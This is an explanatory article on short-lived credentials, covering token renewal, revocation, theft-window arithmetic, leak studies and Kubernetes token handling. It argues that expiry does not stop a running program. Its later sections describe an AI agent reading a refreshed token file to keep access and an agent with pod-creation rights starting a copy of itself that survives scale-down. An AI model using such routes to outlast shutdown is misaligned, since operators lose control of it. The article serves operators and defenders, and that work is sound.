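# Short-lived credentials: a limit on theft, not a way to stop a running program

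## Expiring credentials, the running holder and the stolen copy

A credential is data that a program presents to another system to gain access. It may be a token (a string of characters), a key pair, or a certificate with its private key. A short-lived credential expires minutes or hours after it is created, whereas a password or an old-fashioned API key works until somebody changes it. Cloud platforms routinely give short-lived credentials to ordinary software. Engineers now recommend them for AI agents too, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and use outside tools to carry out a task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, gives theft as the reason for keeping agents' credentials short-lived.

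A thief who copies a short-lived credential can use it only until it expires. The program that received the credential from the platform gets a replacement before then, usually with no person involved, so it keeps running unless someone arranges otherwise.

### One program and its one-hour token

Suppose a program on a rented virtual machine in Google's cloud reads files from Cloud Storage, Google's file-storage service. It needs an access token, which it gets from the metadata server, a service at an address that programs on the machine can reach locally. In GDELT Project's *Simple experiments in GCP performance*, a token arrived in 0.038 seconds, and fetching a token and then using it to list the files in a folder took 0.158 seconds. The metadata server's reply contains the token, its type ("Bearer") and the number of seconds until it expires, which is 3599 in an example on the Google Cloud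 Community forum.

The issuer is the service that creates credentials and decides whether to create the next one. Here it is Google's authorization server, which the program reaches through the metadata server. The verifier is the service that receives a credential and decides whether to accept it, in this case Cloud Storage. A credential's lifetime is the time from issue to expiry. For service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people, the default lifetime is one hour, according to Google Cloud's *Token types*. A caller can request as little as five minutes or as much as twelve hours, but an administrator must change a setting before a caller can request more than one hour.

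The holder is the running program to which the issuer gave the token. If it is still working near the end of the hour, it needs a new token. Replacing the old token before it expires is called renewal ("refresh" or "rotation" in much of the documentation). Renewal is automatic. The metadata server caches the current token and returns it to every caller until five minutes remain, then gives callers a new one. A comment in the source code of *google-cloud-auth 1.11.0*, a Google Cloud library that programmers build into their own software, gives the same five minutes for most of Google's environments and four for its serverless ones.

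A party's renewal path is whatever lets it obtain the next credential. For this program, the path is the metadata server's local address. On other platforms it is a file that the platform keeps rewriting, or a socket (a local communication channel). It can also be a refresh token, which is used only to obtain access tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is part of the standard by which most web services grant programs limited access. It shows a typical issuer's reply, which contains a refresh token and an access token that expires in 3600 seconds. Google's refresh tokens can stay valid until the user withdraws the authorization. The one-hour limit therefore applies to a single access token, and the ability to obtain new ones can last far longer.

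### Bearer tokens, certificates and what the verifier checks

The program's token is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that anyone who possesses it can use in the same ways as any other possessor, without proving control of a cryptographic key. A copy, meaning a credential taken out of the holder's environment and used elsewhere without access to renewal, therefore works as well as the original until it expires. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes an eavesdropper who intercepts a travel-booking agent's token on public Wi-Fi and alters the flight details days after the session ended. That attack works only if the token stays valid for days. Jones and Hardt advised lifetimes of one hour or less to reduce the damage from leaks.

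A certificate, by contrast, is useless to anyone who lacks the matching private key. It contains a name, a public key and an expiry time, signed by the issuer. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they control the matching private keys, so recording a certificate as it crosses the network is not enough to impersonate its holder. Someone who also copies the key file can impersonate the holder until the certificate expires, which is why Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping private keys in dedicated hardware where it is available.

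The two can be combined. Google Cloud lets an AI agent request an access token that works only over a connection the agent has authenticated with its own certificate. A thief who has only the token can't use it. The agent's own access is unaffected, because it has the certificate's private key and can prove this on every connection.

Why rely on an expiry time at all, when the issuer could simply cancel a stolen token? Cancelling a credential before its expiry time is revocation, and many verifiers have no way to learn of it. A common format for access tokens is the JSON Web Token, a small signed document that a verifier can check by itself. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out the checks. The main ones are these:

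- the issuer named in the token is the expected one;
- the token lists this verifier among its intended recipients;
- the signature matches the issuer's published key;
- the current time is before the expiry time, with a leeway of a few minutes at most for clocks that disagree.

None of this requires a message to the issuer, which saves a network request at each access, as Authlib's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* explains. The issuer need not keep a record of the tokens it has created, but without a record it has nothing to revoke.

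*FirecREST v2* (2025) describes a service that lets programs use supercomputers. Its verifiers could send every token back to the issuer for confirmation, which adds requests and delay, or check signatures locally and lose the ability to revoke tokens. The developers accept the loss of revocation and make the tokens very short-lived to compensate. Google's service-account tokens use a different format, but nobody can revoke them either, and they stay valid until they expire. For both kinds of token, expiry is the only event certain to end a thief's use of a stolen copy.

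Bertocci's checks of a token's signature and expiry time also don't show whether the program has finished its task or whether anyone still wants it to run. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through.

### The same token in two places

Suppose the issuer creates token A at 09:00 and a thief finds it in a log file at 09:20. The clock times in this example are invented, but the one-hour lifetime and the five-minute margin are Google's.

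| Time | Running program | Thief's machine |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Receives token A, valid until 10:00 | Has nothing |
| 09:20 | Reads files with token A | Reads the same files with a copy of token A |
| 09:55 | Asks the metadata server again and receives token B, valid until 10:55 | Still reads files with token A |
| 10:00 | Reads files with token B | Cloud Storage refuses token A |
| 10:50 | Receives token C, valid until 11:50 | Has no usable token |

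Between 09:20 and 09:55 Cloud Storage receives the same characters from both machines and can't use the token to distinguish them. At 10:00 token A stops working everywhere, including for the program that first received it, but that program has had token B since 09:55. If it stays busy and renews every 55 minutes, it will replace its token 26 times in a day without missing a request.

The thief's 10:00 request fails with the error that Jones and Hardt specify for this situation, an "invalid_token" code and a note that the access token has expired. Under their standard, the client may then request a new token and try again. A badly written program that never renews early would get the same error, request a new token, and lose a moment's work. The thief has nowhere to send such a request. According to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts*, a service account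 token that a program generates directly comes without a refresh token, so anyone who wants another must repeat the creation process, and having the old token does not help with that.

Uninterrupted service is one of the design's aims, so the program is meant to keep running past 10:00. An operator would report a bug if an agent stopped every hour in the middle of its work. Kasselman and colleagues, whose draft an internet-standards working group has since adopted, describe renewal as automatic and list among its benefits that it removes "the risks of downtime as a result of credential expiry." In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) likewise notes that long-running tasks may outlast their first access tokens and so need a secure way to refresh them.

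### Four cases

The thief in the timeline had only the token. An intruder who can run commands on the virtual machine can keep getting new tokens, because the metadata server will answer the intruder's requests as readily as the program's. IETF's *Workload Identity* (2026), a draft on how programs receive their credentials, warns that the security of such local services "relies heavily on network isolation". A stolen refresh token can also let a thief get new tokens, though for Google's the thief would also need the client's credentials, such as its ID and secret.

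The holder can also lose access if the issuer refuses to renew the credential and lets the current one expire. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes this as a form of revocation. Its tokens last about five minutes and agents have to refresh them, so a failed refresh shows that the permission is gone.

| Who has the credential | Does expiry end access? | When? |
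|---|---|---|
| A thief with a copy and no renewal path | Yes | When the copied token expires (10:00 in the timeline), plus any leeway for clocks |
| A thief who can also renew | No | Access continues until the thief loses the renewal path or the issuer refuses, and the last token then expires |
| A holder with automatic renewal | No | Expiry sets no end; a new token arrives before each old one runs out |
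| A holder whose renewal the issuer refuses | Yes | When the last token issued before the refusal expires, at most one lifetime later |

A credential's lifetime matters only in the rows where the answer is yes. Cutting it from an hour to five minutes gives a thief far less time to use a stolen copy, and it shortens the wait for the credential to expire after a renewal is refused by the same factor. The only effect on a holder with automatic renewal is that it renews more often.

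The timing of a refusal can also matter. If the issuer starts refusing at 09:30, the program in the timeline loses access at 10:00. If it starts at 09:56, the program already has token B and can continue until 10:55, which is a long time for software. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, and considers time-based expiry "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". Limiting the number of operations a credential allows would bound the damage more predictably.

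Some designers already handle ending a session separately from limiting theft. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a design for protecting small companies' cloud data in which every session token expires after one hour, whether or not anyone is using it. The stated purpose is to limit the value of a leaked token. Two other mechanisms end the session itself. Closing the software revokes the token at once, and if the software crashes, the token expires after a few missed check-ins with the server.

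Someone who wants a program to stop usually wants more than a dead token. A program has stopped, in the sense used here, when it can cause no further effects on the systems it had access to. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that even after a token is revoked, an operation already in preparation may still go through. If renewal is automatic, expiry does not stop the program at all, because the program never runs out of valid tokens, though an operator who hears that "the permission expires in an hour" may well take it to mean that the program will be harmless by then.

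## How far a short lifetime limits theft

Designers shortened credential lifetimes mainly because thieves copy credentials, and they have given that reason in standards and design papers since the early 1990s. The protection depends on how old a credential is when a thief copies it and how quickly the thief uses it.

### The reasons designers gave

Kerberos is a system through which people and programs log on to network services. Its credentials are called tickets. A program that runs for days could hold a ticket that stays valid for days, but Neuman (2005) points out in *Kerberos V5* that a thief could then use a stolen ticket for just as long. The program could instead take short-lived tickets and log on again whenever one expired. Neuman considers this riskier, because the program would have to keep its secret key at hand the whole time, and the key is worth more to a thief than any ticket.

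Kerberos has renewable tickets, which carry two expiry times. The first is when the current ticket expires, and the program must present the ticket to the issuer before then to get a fresh one. The second is when the issuer stops renewing the ticket. At each renewal, the issuer may check a list of tickets reported stolen and refuse to renew any ticket on it. Until somebody reports the theft, a thief who took both the ticket and its session key (the encryption key that goes with it) can request renewals just as the program can.

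In 1993, when the standard was still a draft, Shyh-Wei Luan objected on the Kerberos mailing list that renewal looked unnecessary, because a program could limit theft equally well by requesting short tickets and replacing them as they expired. Kohl (1993), in *The renewable-tickets feature*, replied that this works only for a program with a ticket-granting ticket, which Kerberos exchanges for tickets to individual services. Kohl would not entrust one to an unattended batch job, and would instead give the job a renewable ticket for the one service it needed. An intruder who broke into the job would then get a renewable ticket for that service but could not use it to get tickets for others.

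*OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, 2013), which gives guidance for the OAuth standard, lists three threats that a short expiration time helps against: replay (the reuse of an intercepted token), leaks, and online guessing. It suggests shorter lifetimes where a thief could do more damage, from a few minutes for payments to hours for reading a contact list. Lodderstedt also considers how long an operator is willing to wait for a change in permissions to take effect, which is unrelated to theft. This does affect the running program, since an issuer can leave a withdrawn permission out of the next token, but the issuer has to decide to do so because expiration alone doesn't withdraw a permission.

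The IETF, which publishes internet standards, updated its OAuth advice in January 2025 and kept its reasoning about leaked tokens. According to the update, refresh tokens add to security because they let the issuer keep access tokens short-lived, which limits the damage if one leaks.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs identities that other programs can check, and SPIRE is software that implements it. In *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, Vega (2020) warns that someone who steals a program's key can impersonate the program, and writes, "The solution to this is short lived keys and certificates." The default lifetime is one hour. Vega explains that every program must therefore receive new keys automatically, before the old ones expire, so the designers added automatic renewal to make short lifetimes practical.

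### How long a copy keeps working

The value of a stolen copy can be worked out from two numbers. Let L be the credential's lifetime and f the fraction of the lifetime after which the holder renews. The holder uses each token from the moment of issue until the token reaches age fL, and then switches to a new one. A thief who copies the current token at a random moment gets one whose age lies somewhere between zero and fL, with every age equally likely. The time left is L minus that age:

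- a copy taken just after issue lasts L;
- a copy taken just before renewal lasts (1 − f)L;
- the average age is fL/2, so the average copy lasts L − fL/2, which equals L(1 − f/2).

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, starts to replace a token at 80% of its lifetime, so f is 0.8. The table applies the formula to this and other values of f.

| Lifetime (L) | When the holder renews | f | Shortest-lived copy | Longest-lived copy | Average copy |
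|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | After 48 minutes | 0.8 | 12 minutes | 60 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 1 hour | After 30 minutes | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 30 minutes | After 24 minutes | 0.8 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 6 hours | 5 minutes before expiry | 0.986 | 5 minutes | 6 hours | About 3 hours |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from an hour to 30 minutes reduces the average time a thief can use a stolen one from 36 minutes to 18. The holder keeps its access but renews 60 times a day instead of 30.

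Renewing tokens earlier without shortening their lifetime helps a thief. With one-hour tokens, renewing at minute 30 instead of minute 48 raises the average time a stolen copy remains valid from 36 minutes to 45. The holder always carries a fairly new token, so the thief gets one with more time left, and it stays valid after the holder replaces it. An operator who sees a program fetch a new token every half hour can't conclude that a stolen one expires within half an hour.

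Kubernetes' older tokens had no expiry, and according to its *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), a compromised one worked for as long as the account existed. Many programs relied on this and read their token only once. To avoid breaking them during the changeover, Kubernetes issued tokens valid for a year but told the programs that they would expire within one to two hours. Programs that followed the stated expiry renewed their tokens every hour or so, but a thief who copied one could use it for nearly a year, because L in the formula depends on the expiry time that the verifier enforces rather than the one the program is told.

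A verifier that tolerates clock differences also gives the thief more time. Two minutes of leeway adds about 6% to the 36 minutes that a stolen copy of a one-hour token lasts on average. A copy of a five-minute token renewed at the same fraction of its lifetime lasts three minutes on average, so the same leeway adds two-thirds. Lodderstedt notes that short lifetimes require more precise clocks and more renewals.

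The formula assumes that the theft happens at a random moment. An intruder who can watch the program may wait for a renewal, copy the token right after it, and get the full lifetime L every time. A token found in last week's log file will already have expired.

### How quickly thieves act

A stolen credential that expires in 36 minutes is harmless if the thief needs an hour to start using it. Security researchers have measured this delay by planting working keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud, in places where thieves look for them. The keys give access to nothing valuable, and each use alerts the researchers.

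CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes five days in May 2026 during which a decoy server, made to look like AI infrastructure, exposed keys in its configuration files. In six cases, a key was used between 30 and 105 seconds after it was read, and in four of those the delay was under 90 seconds. In one case, a machine tried 1,139 file paths in 19 seconds and found a key, which a different machine used less than 50 seconds after the theft. That is too fast for a person to have passed the key along. In a seventh case the delay was 37 minutes, which CyberDesserts attributes to a program working through a queue of stolen keys in batches.

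Thieves need longer when they first have to find the leak. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports an experiment with 75 private repositories (project folders on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code). Codatus put a key in each and made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Nobody touched a key in the first six minutes after the repositories became public, and most first visits came around minute eight.

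How soon someone tries a leaked key depends heavily on the site where it leaks. In Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, researchers published planted keys on three code-hosting sites. On GitHub, outsiders used the key 43 times in the first hour. On GitLab they used it twice, and on Bitbucket nobody used it in 48 hours. Someone tested the SANS Internet Storm Center's planted keys within minutes on GitHub, but only after days elsewhere. Almost all of the attempts on its GitHub keys came from one company, so not everyone who tries a planted key early is a criminal.

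For each of these delays d between the theft and the thief's first use, the chance that the copy has already expired is (d − (1 − f)L) / fL, or zero if that is negative and one if it exceeds one. The table assumes that f is 0.8 and that there is no leeway for clock differences.

| Delay before first use | 1-hour token already expired | 10-minute token already expired | 5-minute token already expired |
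|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds (typical of CyberDesserts' fast cases) | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 8 minutes (most first visits in Codatus' test) | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| 37 minutes (CyberDesserts' slow case) | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The 8-minute row is rougher than the others because Codatus measured from when the repository became public, not from when a visitor read the key. Even so, a one-hour lifetime clearly does not stop a fast thief from starting. A thief who acts after 90 seconds has more than 34 minutes left on an average one-hour copy. Five-minute tokens would lock out all of the slower thieves but only about one in eight of those who act after 90 seconds.

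A thief can do harm in less than half an hour. One of the thieves in the CyberDesserts experiment took six minutes to check the key's identity and try Amazon's storage, email and notification services in turn. In a real break-in that Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated, the intruder found working AWS keys in publicly readable storage. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) quotes Sysdig's finding that the intruder successfully ran code in the victim's account eight minutes after the theft, which included time spent looking for administrators. The intruder went on to use 19 different identities in the account. The stolen keys belonged to a user account, so the intruder had no expiry time to beat. Even so, the eight minutes it took to run code were fewer than the 12 that a one-hour token renewed at 80% of its lifetime would have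 left at minimum.

Expiry protects far more against thieves who use a credential later. Three machines that had never contacted the CyberDesserts decoy server used a key taken from it, and they were still checking the key at least 17 hours after the researchers shut the server down. In the Codatus experiment, one group rechecked its captured keys for a day, and 38 of the 139 uses by outsiders came after the repositories were private again. A one-hour token would have been useless to all these late users.

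GitHub's scanner reported each exposed key to AWS, but AWS did not restrict the keys until 4.5 to 9 hours after publication, by which time a short-lived credential would have expired. Revocation can be much faster when it is automated. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, a script revoked a GitHub token 12 seconds after a programmer published it. Such a script has to detect the leak first, whereas a short-lived token expires even if nobody learns of the theft.

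People often don't learn that a credential has leaked, or don't act when they do. Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket in the fall of 2025 and told users and partners about them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. In 63.7% of the repositories with live secrets, the developers had made no attempt at a fix, and in another 33% they had overwritten the file but left the secret in its history. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports a later study by the same company, in which 9,308 of 10,616 leaked AWS key pairs still worked and 768 of the working keys gave full administrative control of a company's account. A credential that expires after an hour gives a thief far less time than these did, though a fast thief can still do damage within the hour.

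### Stolen tokens that expired first

In March 2025, an attack exposed both short-lived and long-lived credentials in the same logs. Attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small component that lists which files a proposed edit changes. Many programmers had added it to the automated jobs that test and publish their code on GitHub. The altered component printed each job's secrets into the job's log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

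According to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*, 5,416 repositories referred to the component, 614 ran it during the attack, and 218 printed secrets. Most of these secrets were access tokens that GitHub issues to automated jobs. OX Security decoded two tokens from one log and identified them as temporary, valid for at most 24 hours. Both had expired.

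GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, thinks the attackers made the temporary tokens harder to exploit by leaving the secrets in logs scattered across many projects. The attackers probably couldn't collect secrets from those logs quickly and automatically. The slow collection would have mattered much less for the AWS keys and GitHub personal access tokens in the same logs, which can remain valid for months or longer.

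It is hard to say how much of the rescue was due to expiry. When GitGuardian tested the leaked secrets, it could confirm only 1% as valid. It took this as a sign that project owners had cleaned up promptly, and many had deleted their logs, but such a test cannot distinguish expired tokens from revoked ones. The case still fits the delay table. Expiry works best when a thief has to spend hours gathering what has leaked, and attackers who send each token straight to their own server avoid that delay.

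### A thief who can get the next credential

So far, the thief has had only a copy of the credential. If the thief can also renew it, the lifetime L no longer limits how long the thief can keep using the stolen access.

The 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank, shows how this happens. The bank kept customer records in Amazon's cloud behind a misconfigured firewall, which was a program running on a virtual machine. An outsider could trick the firewall into forwarding a request to the machine's metadata service, Amazon's counterpart to Google's metadata server, and sending back the reply. The FBI's criminal complaint describes a file containing three commands, which obtained credentials for the firewall's account, listed the storage folders the account could open, and copied their contents. The intruder took records on about 106 million people in March. The bank found out in July, when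 someone outside the company emailed it.

Those credentials were temporary, but the intruder could get new ones by running the first command again. A copy of a six-hour credential renewed five minutes before expiry lasts about three hours on average, whereas the intruder could keep getting new credentials for nearly four months, until the bank corrected the firewall's configuration. If the lifetime had been five minutes, the intruder would only have had to run the command more often.

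Binding a token to a cryptographic key protects less against an intruder inside the program's environment than against someone who has only copied the token. Even if the key sits in protected hardware, the intruder may still be able to have the hardware sign requests. According to the IETF, the remaining protection applies while the client is offline and the intruder cannot reach the hardware.

Replacing credentials by hand can fail in the same way. In late February 2026, an attacker broke into the systems behind Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. On March 1 its maintainers disclosed the attack and replaced their credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* explains that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets. Aqua Security found that the attacker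 had kept some access through credentials that were still valid. On March 19 the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component to malicious code and published a malicious version of the scanner itself. The team contained this second attack in about three hours.

Expiry limits theft less when the thief can guess the next credential, and the best measurements of this come from passwords. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. Many users made a small change to the old one, such as raising a number by one. The researchers wrote a program that learned these habits and used them to guess a later password from an old one. It found 41% of the later passwords within seconds when guessing offline, where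 nothing limits the number of attempts. For 17% of the accounts, about five guesses at the login page were enough.

In *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) calculated how much regular password changes help against an attacker who tries every possible password. Suppose the attacker has time to try each one once. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user switches to a new random password k times at equal intervals, so that the attacker tries 1/k of the possibilities in each interval, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. That chance is 75% for k = 2, and it never falls below about 63%, however often the user changes the password. They concluded that the benefit of forced changes is minor at best. They also pointed out that changing a stolen password does not keep out an attacker who has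 already used it to install another way in.

Programs' tokens don't share the weakness that Zhang and colleagues exploited. Lodderstedt recommends that these tokens contain at least 128 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess the next token from the last. A thief therefore has to get the next token from the issuer, which gives the issuer a chance to notice.

OAuth can use renewal to detect a stolen refresh token. Under refresh token rotation, which the IETF guidance describes, the issuer sends a new refresh token with every renewal and invalidates the previous one. If a thief and the program both hold the same refresh token, one of them will eventually present it after the other has used it. The issuer can't tell which is the thief, so it revokes the current refresh token, and neither can renew again.

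Suppose the program uses one-hour access tokens and renews them after 48 minutes. If a thief steals its refresh token and uses it at once, the program is left with an invalid one, and its next attempt to renew, at most 48 minutes later, reveals the theft. If the thief renewed just before that attempt and the issuer can't revoke access tokens, the thief can use the last one for another hour. The thief's access therefore ends at most 108 minutes after the theft.

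Refresh token rotation depends on the program being active to detect theft. If the program has finished or crashed, nobody presents the old refresh token, and the thief can keep renewing unnoticed. Rotation also produces false alarms when several machines share one refresh token, a problem Lodderstedt raised in 2013. When the alarm is real, the legitimate program loses access along with the thief until somebody authorizes the program again.

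## Kubernetes service account tokens: renewal and what ends it

In Kubernetes, a separate component requests replacement tokens on a running program's behalf about every 48 minutes, whether or not the program has used the last one.

Kubernetes runs programs in pods. A pod is one or more containers (isolated environments for programs) that Kubernetes starts and removes together. An agent on each machine, the kubelet, starts that machine's pods and keeps them running. People and programs use the API server to read and change the state of the cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages. The API server also issues the tokens and usually verifies them.

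Kubernetes (2026) describes service account tokens as the main built-in identity mechanism before version 1.37, which came out in August 2026 and also offers certificates for pods.

### The renewal loop

Every pod runs under a service account, and several pods can share one. The token proves which service account a program belongs to. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* and Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explain how the token reaches the program and how the kubelet replaces it:

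1. When someone creates a pod, the API server checks that its service account exists. If the pod names no account, the API server assigns one called "default". It then adds a folder to the pod to hold the token, unless the pod or the account has opted out.
2. The kubelet asks the API server for a token through an interface called TokenRequest. It can do this only for pods on its own machine.
3. The API server signs a JSON Web Token that contains the names of the account and the pod and an expiry time. The kubelet writes it to a file in the folder.
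4. The kubelet requests a new token once the current one is older than 80% of its lifetime or older than 24 hours, and replaces the file's contents.
5. The program reads the file again and uses the new token.

The 2019 Kubernetes design document gives the same two thresholds, 80% of the token's lifetime and 24 hours. The minimum lifetime is ten minutes and the default is one hour, so the kubelet replaces a default token after 48 minutes. The 24-hour threshold matters only for lifetimes above 30 hours, since 80% of 30 hours is 24. If an operator requests a seven-day token, the kubelet replaces it daily, but a copy stolen before the replacement still has at least six days left before it expires.

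The program is responsible for reloading the token after the kubelet replaces it. The Kubernetes documentation suggests reading the file on a schedule, for example every five minutes, without tracking the expiry time. That works for a one-hour token, which has 12 minutes left when the kubelet replaces it. A ten-minute token has only two minutes left, so a program that rereads the file every five minutes could use an expired token for up to three minutes.

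Some programs read the token file only once, when they start. If the API server enforces the one-hour expiry, it refuses such a program's requests after an hour, even though the file contains a valid token. Restarting the program would restore its access, though an operator could easily conclude that expiry had stopped it. An AI agent that can run commands could get the valid token by opening the file. The official client libraries, which programmers use to connect to the API server, have reread the file automatically for years, and the Python library has done so since version 12.0.0.

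The program therefore renews its access by reading the file. Any container in the pod that mounts the folder can read the file too, and in some configurations so can every user account in the container. An intruder who can keep reading the file gets each new token when the program does.

### One-hour tokens that work for a year

By default, the token in that file works for much longer than an hour, because Kubernetes still applies the one-year extension it introduced for the move to expiring tokens. The setting that controls this, `--service-account-extend-token-expiration`, is on by default in version 1.36, according to the command reference in Kubernetes' *Feature Gates*.

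The API server identifies the tokens to extend by their requested lifetime. For the token that every pod gets automatically, Kubernetes requests 3,607 seconds, a number that other requests are unlikely to match. The forum thread *Wrong "exp" date in projected serviceaccount token* traces this number to a constant in the source code. For requests with exactly that lifetime, the API server issues a token valid for a year but reports to the kubelet that it expires in 3,607 seconds, so the kubelet renews it on the one-hour schedule.

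A sample token in the Kubernetes documentation shows both times. It expires 31,536,000 seconds (365 days) after issue, and its "warnafter" field is set to 3,607 seconds after issue. A token requested with any lifetime other than 3,607 seconds, such as two hours, doesn't get the extension.

An administrator can set a maximum token lifetime for the cluster, but the extension can exceed any maximum of 3,607 seconds or more. A cluster with a two-hour maximum can still issue year-long tokens to its pods. A one-hour maximum prevents this because it cuts the request to 3,600 seconds, which doesn't trigger the extension. If a separate service signs the cluster's tokens, that service can also have a maximum lifetime, which the extension can't exceed.

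Companies that run Kubernetes for their customers have mostly kept the extension:

- AWS extends tokens to 90 days on its Kubernetes service, EKS, and rejects older ones.
- Alibaba Cloud's *Resolve ServiceAccount token expiration issues in Kubernetes 1.22+*, updated in February 2026, gives a validity of one year. It warns that programs with old client libraries may fail when that year ends.
- Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* also gives one year as the default.
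- Gardener, software for operating many clusters, leaves the extension on but lets operators change the setting.

The extension removes most of the theft protection that a one-hour lifetime would give. If tokens really expired after an hour, a stolen copy would work for 36 minutes on average, by the formula for remaining lifetime. With the extension, a copy stolen at any point in the 48-minute cycle works for nearly a year, more than 14,000 times as long. On EKS, it works for nearly 90 days.

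A copied token often stops working sooner, because the API server also rejects a token once its pod no longer exists. If a team replaces all its pods every week to install a new release, a copied token lasts a week at most. The full year is a risk mainly for pods that are rarely replaced.

After the "warnafter" time, the API server still accepts the token but marks the request as stale in its audit log of requests. The mark includes the name of the service account, which in AWS's example belongs to the log forwarder Fluent Bit. Operators use these marks to find programs that don't reread their token file. They could also use them to look for theft, though a thief who finishes within the hour leaves no mark. In a cluster where every program rereads its file, a request with a stale token probably comes from something other than those programs.

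The security company Tenable recommends turning the extension off, because a stolen token could otherwise remain valid for a long time. Programs that read the file only once would then lose access after an hour, so the Kubernetes design document advises operators to find and fix them first. Turning the extension off does not affect tokens the API server has already signed with a one-year expiry. Operators have to replace the pods to get rid of those tokens.

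### Why operators delete the pod

According to the Kubernetes documentation, there is "no specific mechanism to invalidate" a token from TokenRequest. The API server keeps no central record of the tokens it has issued, so an operator can't cancel a particular one. A cluster with 1,000 pods creates about 30,000 tokens a day if each pod gets a new one every 48 minutes.

If an operator no longer trusts a pod's token, the documentation advises deleting the pod. This works because each token contains the pod's name and its UID, an identifier that Kubernetes never gives to another pod. When a program presents the token, the API server looks for a pod with that name and UID. If it finds none, it refuses the token, even if the token hasn't expired. A replacement pod with the same name has a different UID, so the old token remains invalid.

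When a pod is deleted, Kubernetes first gives the program a grace period to shut down, and the token still works during that time. The pod's deletion timestamp is normally the time of the delete request plus the grace period. If the pod is still in the API server's records 60 seconds after that timestamp, for instance because another component has to finish cleaning up, the API server starts refusing the token.

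For example, if an operator deletes a pod at 09:30:00 with a grace period of 30 seconds, the deletion timestamp is 09:30:30. The API server refuses the pod's token as soon as the pod's record disappears, and from 09:31:30 even if the record still exists. Without the extension, a token issued at 09:29 would have worked until 10:29.

Only the API server checks whether the pod still exists. Other services can accept Kubernetes tokens, and many verify them offline with the API server's published public keys. Such a service checks only the signature and expiry time, so it accepts a deleted pod's token until the token expires. The documentation gives an example of a pod with a two-hour token for a separate service called "vault". If the operator deletes that pod just after the token is renewed, a service that verifies offline would accept a copy of the token for almost two more hours.

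A service can avoid this by sending each token to the API server through an interface called TokenReview. The API server then checks that the pod still exists. The service can't confirm tokens this way while the API server is down.

An extended token is meant for the API server, so other services should reject it. But if an outside service is configured to accept tokens meant for the API server and verify them offline, it will accept a copy of the extended token for up to a year, even after the pod is gone.

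### What each action does

Deleting a pod invalidates a token stolen from it, but often doesn't stop the program. Most long-running pods belong to a controller, which Kubernetes defines as a loop that watches the cluster and tries to move its current state towards the desired one. If an operator has asked for one copy of an agent and deletes its pod, the controller creates a replacement. The new pod runs the same program under the same service account, and the kubelet gets it a new token.

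The table compares this with the operator's other options. It assumes that a controller manages the pod, that a thief has one copied token and can't read the token file again, and that the program rereads that file. In every case, work that the program has already handed to other systems can continue.

| Action | Running program | Copy presented to the API server | Copy presented to an offline verifier |
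|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Keeps running and gets new tokens | Works until it expires: up to an hour without the extension, up to a year with it (90 days on EKS) | Works until it expires |
| Delete the pod | Ends, but a replacement starts with a new token | Fails once the pod's record is gone, at most 60 seconds after the deletion timestamp | Works until it expires |
| Scale to zero | Ends, with no replacement | Fails, as when the pod is deleted | Works until it expires |
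| Delete the service account | Keeps running but loses access to the API server; can use outside services until its last token expires | Fails once the account's record is gone, at most 60 seconds after its deletion timestamp | Works until it expires |
| Remove the account's permissions | Keeps running and gets new tokens, but the API server refuses its requests | The API server accepts the token but refuses the requests | Works until it expires |

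Scaling to zero means setting the desired number of copies to zero, so the controller removes the pod and doesn't replace it. This is the only action in the table that ends the program and keeps it from coming back, but it lasts only until the number is raised again. Deployment software that regularly reapplies a saved configuration might raise it without anyone noticing. If the program has permission to create pods, it could also have already started a second copy of itself elsewhere in the cluster, which would keep running. An operator who suspects this should remove that permission before scaling to zero.

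Deleting the service account stops renewal. The kubelet requests each token for the account by name, so its next request fails and the last token stays in the file until it expires. The API server rejects that token almost at once, but a verifier that checks tokens offline may still accept a one-hour token for most of an hour. The program keeps running and can do anything that doesn't require a token. The API server rejects any new pod that names the deleted account, so a controller can't replace the pod if it crashes.

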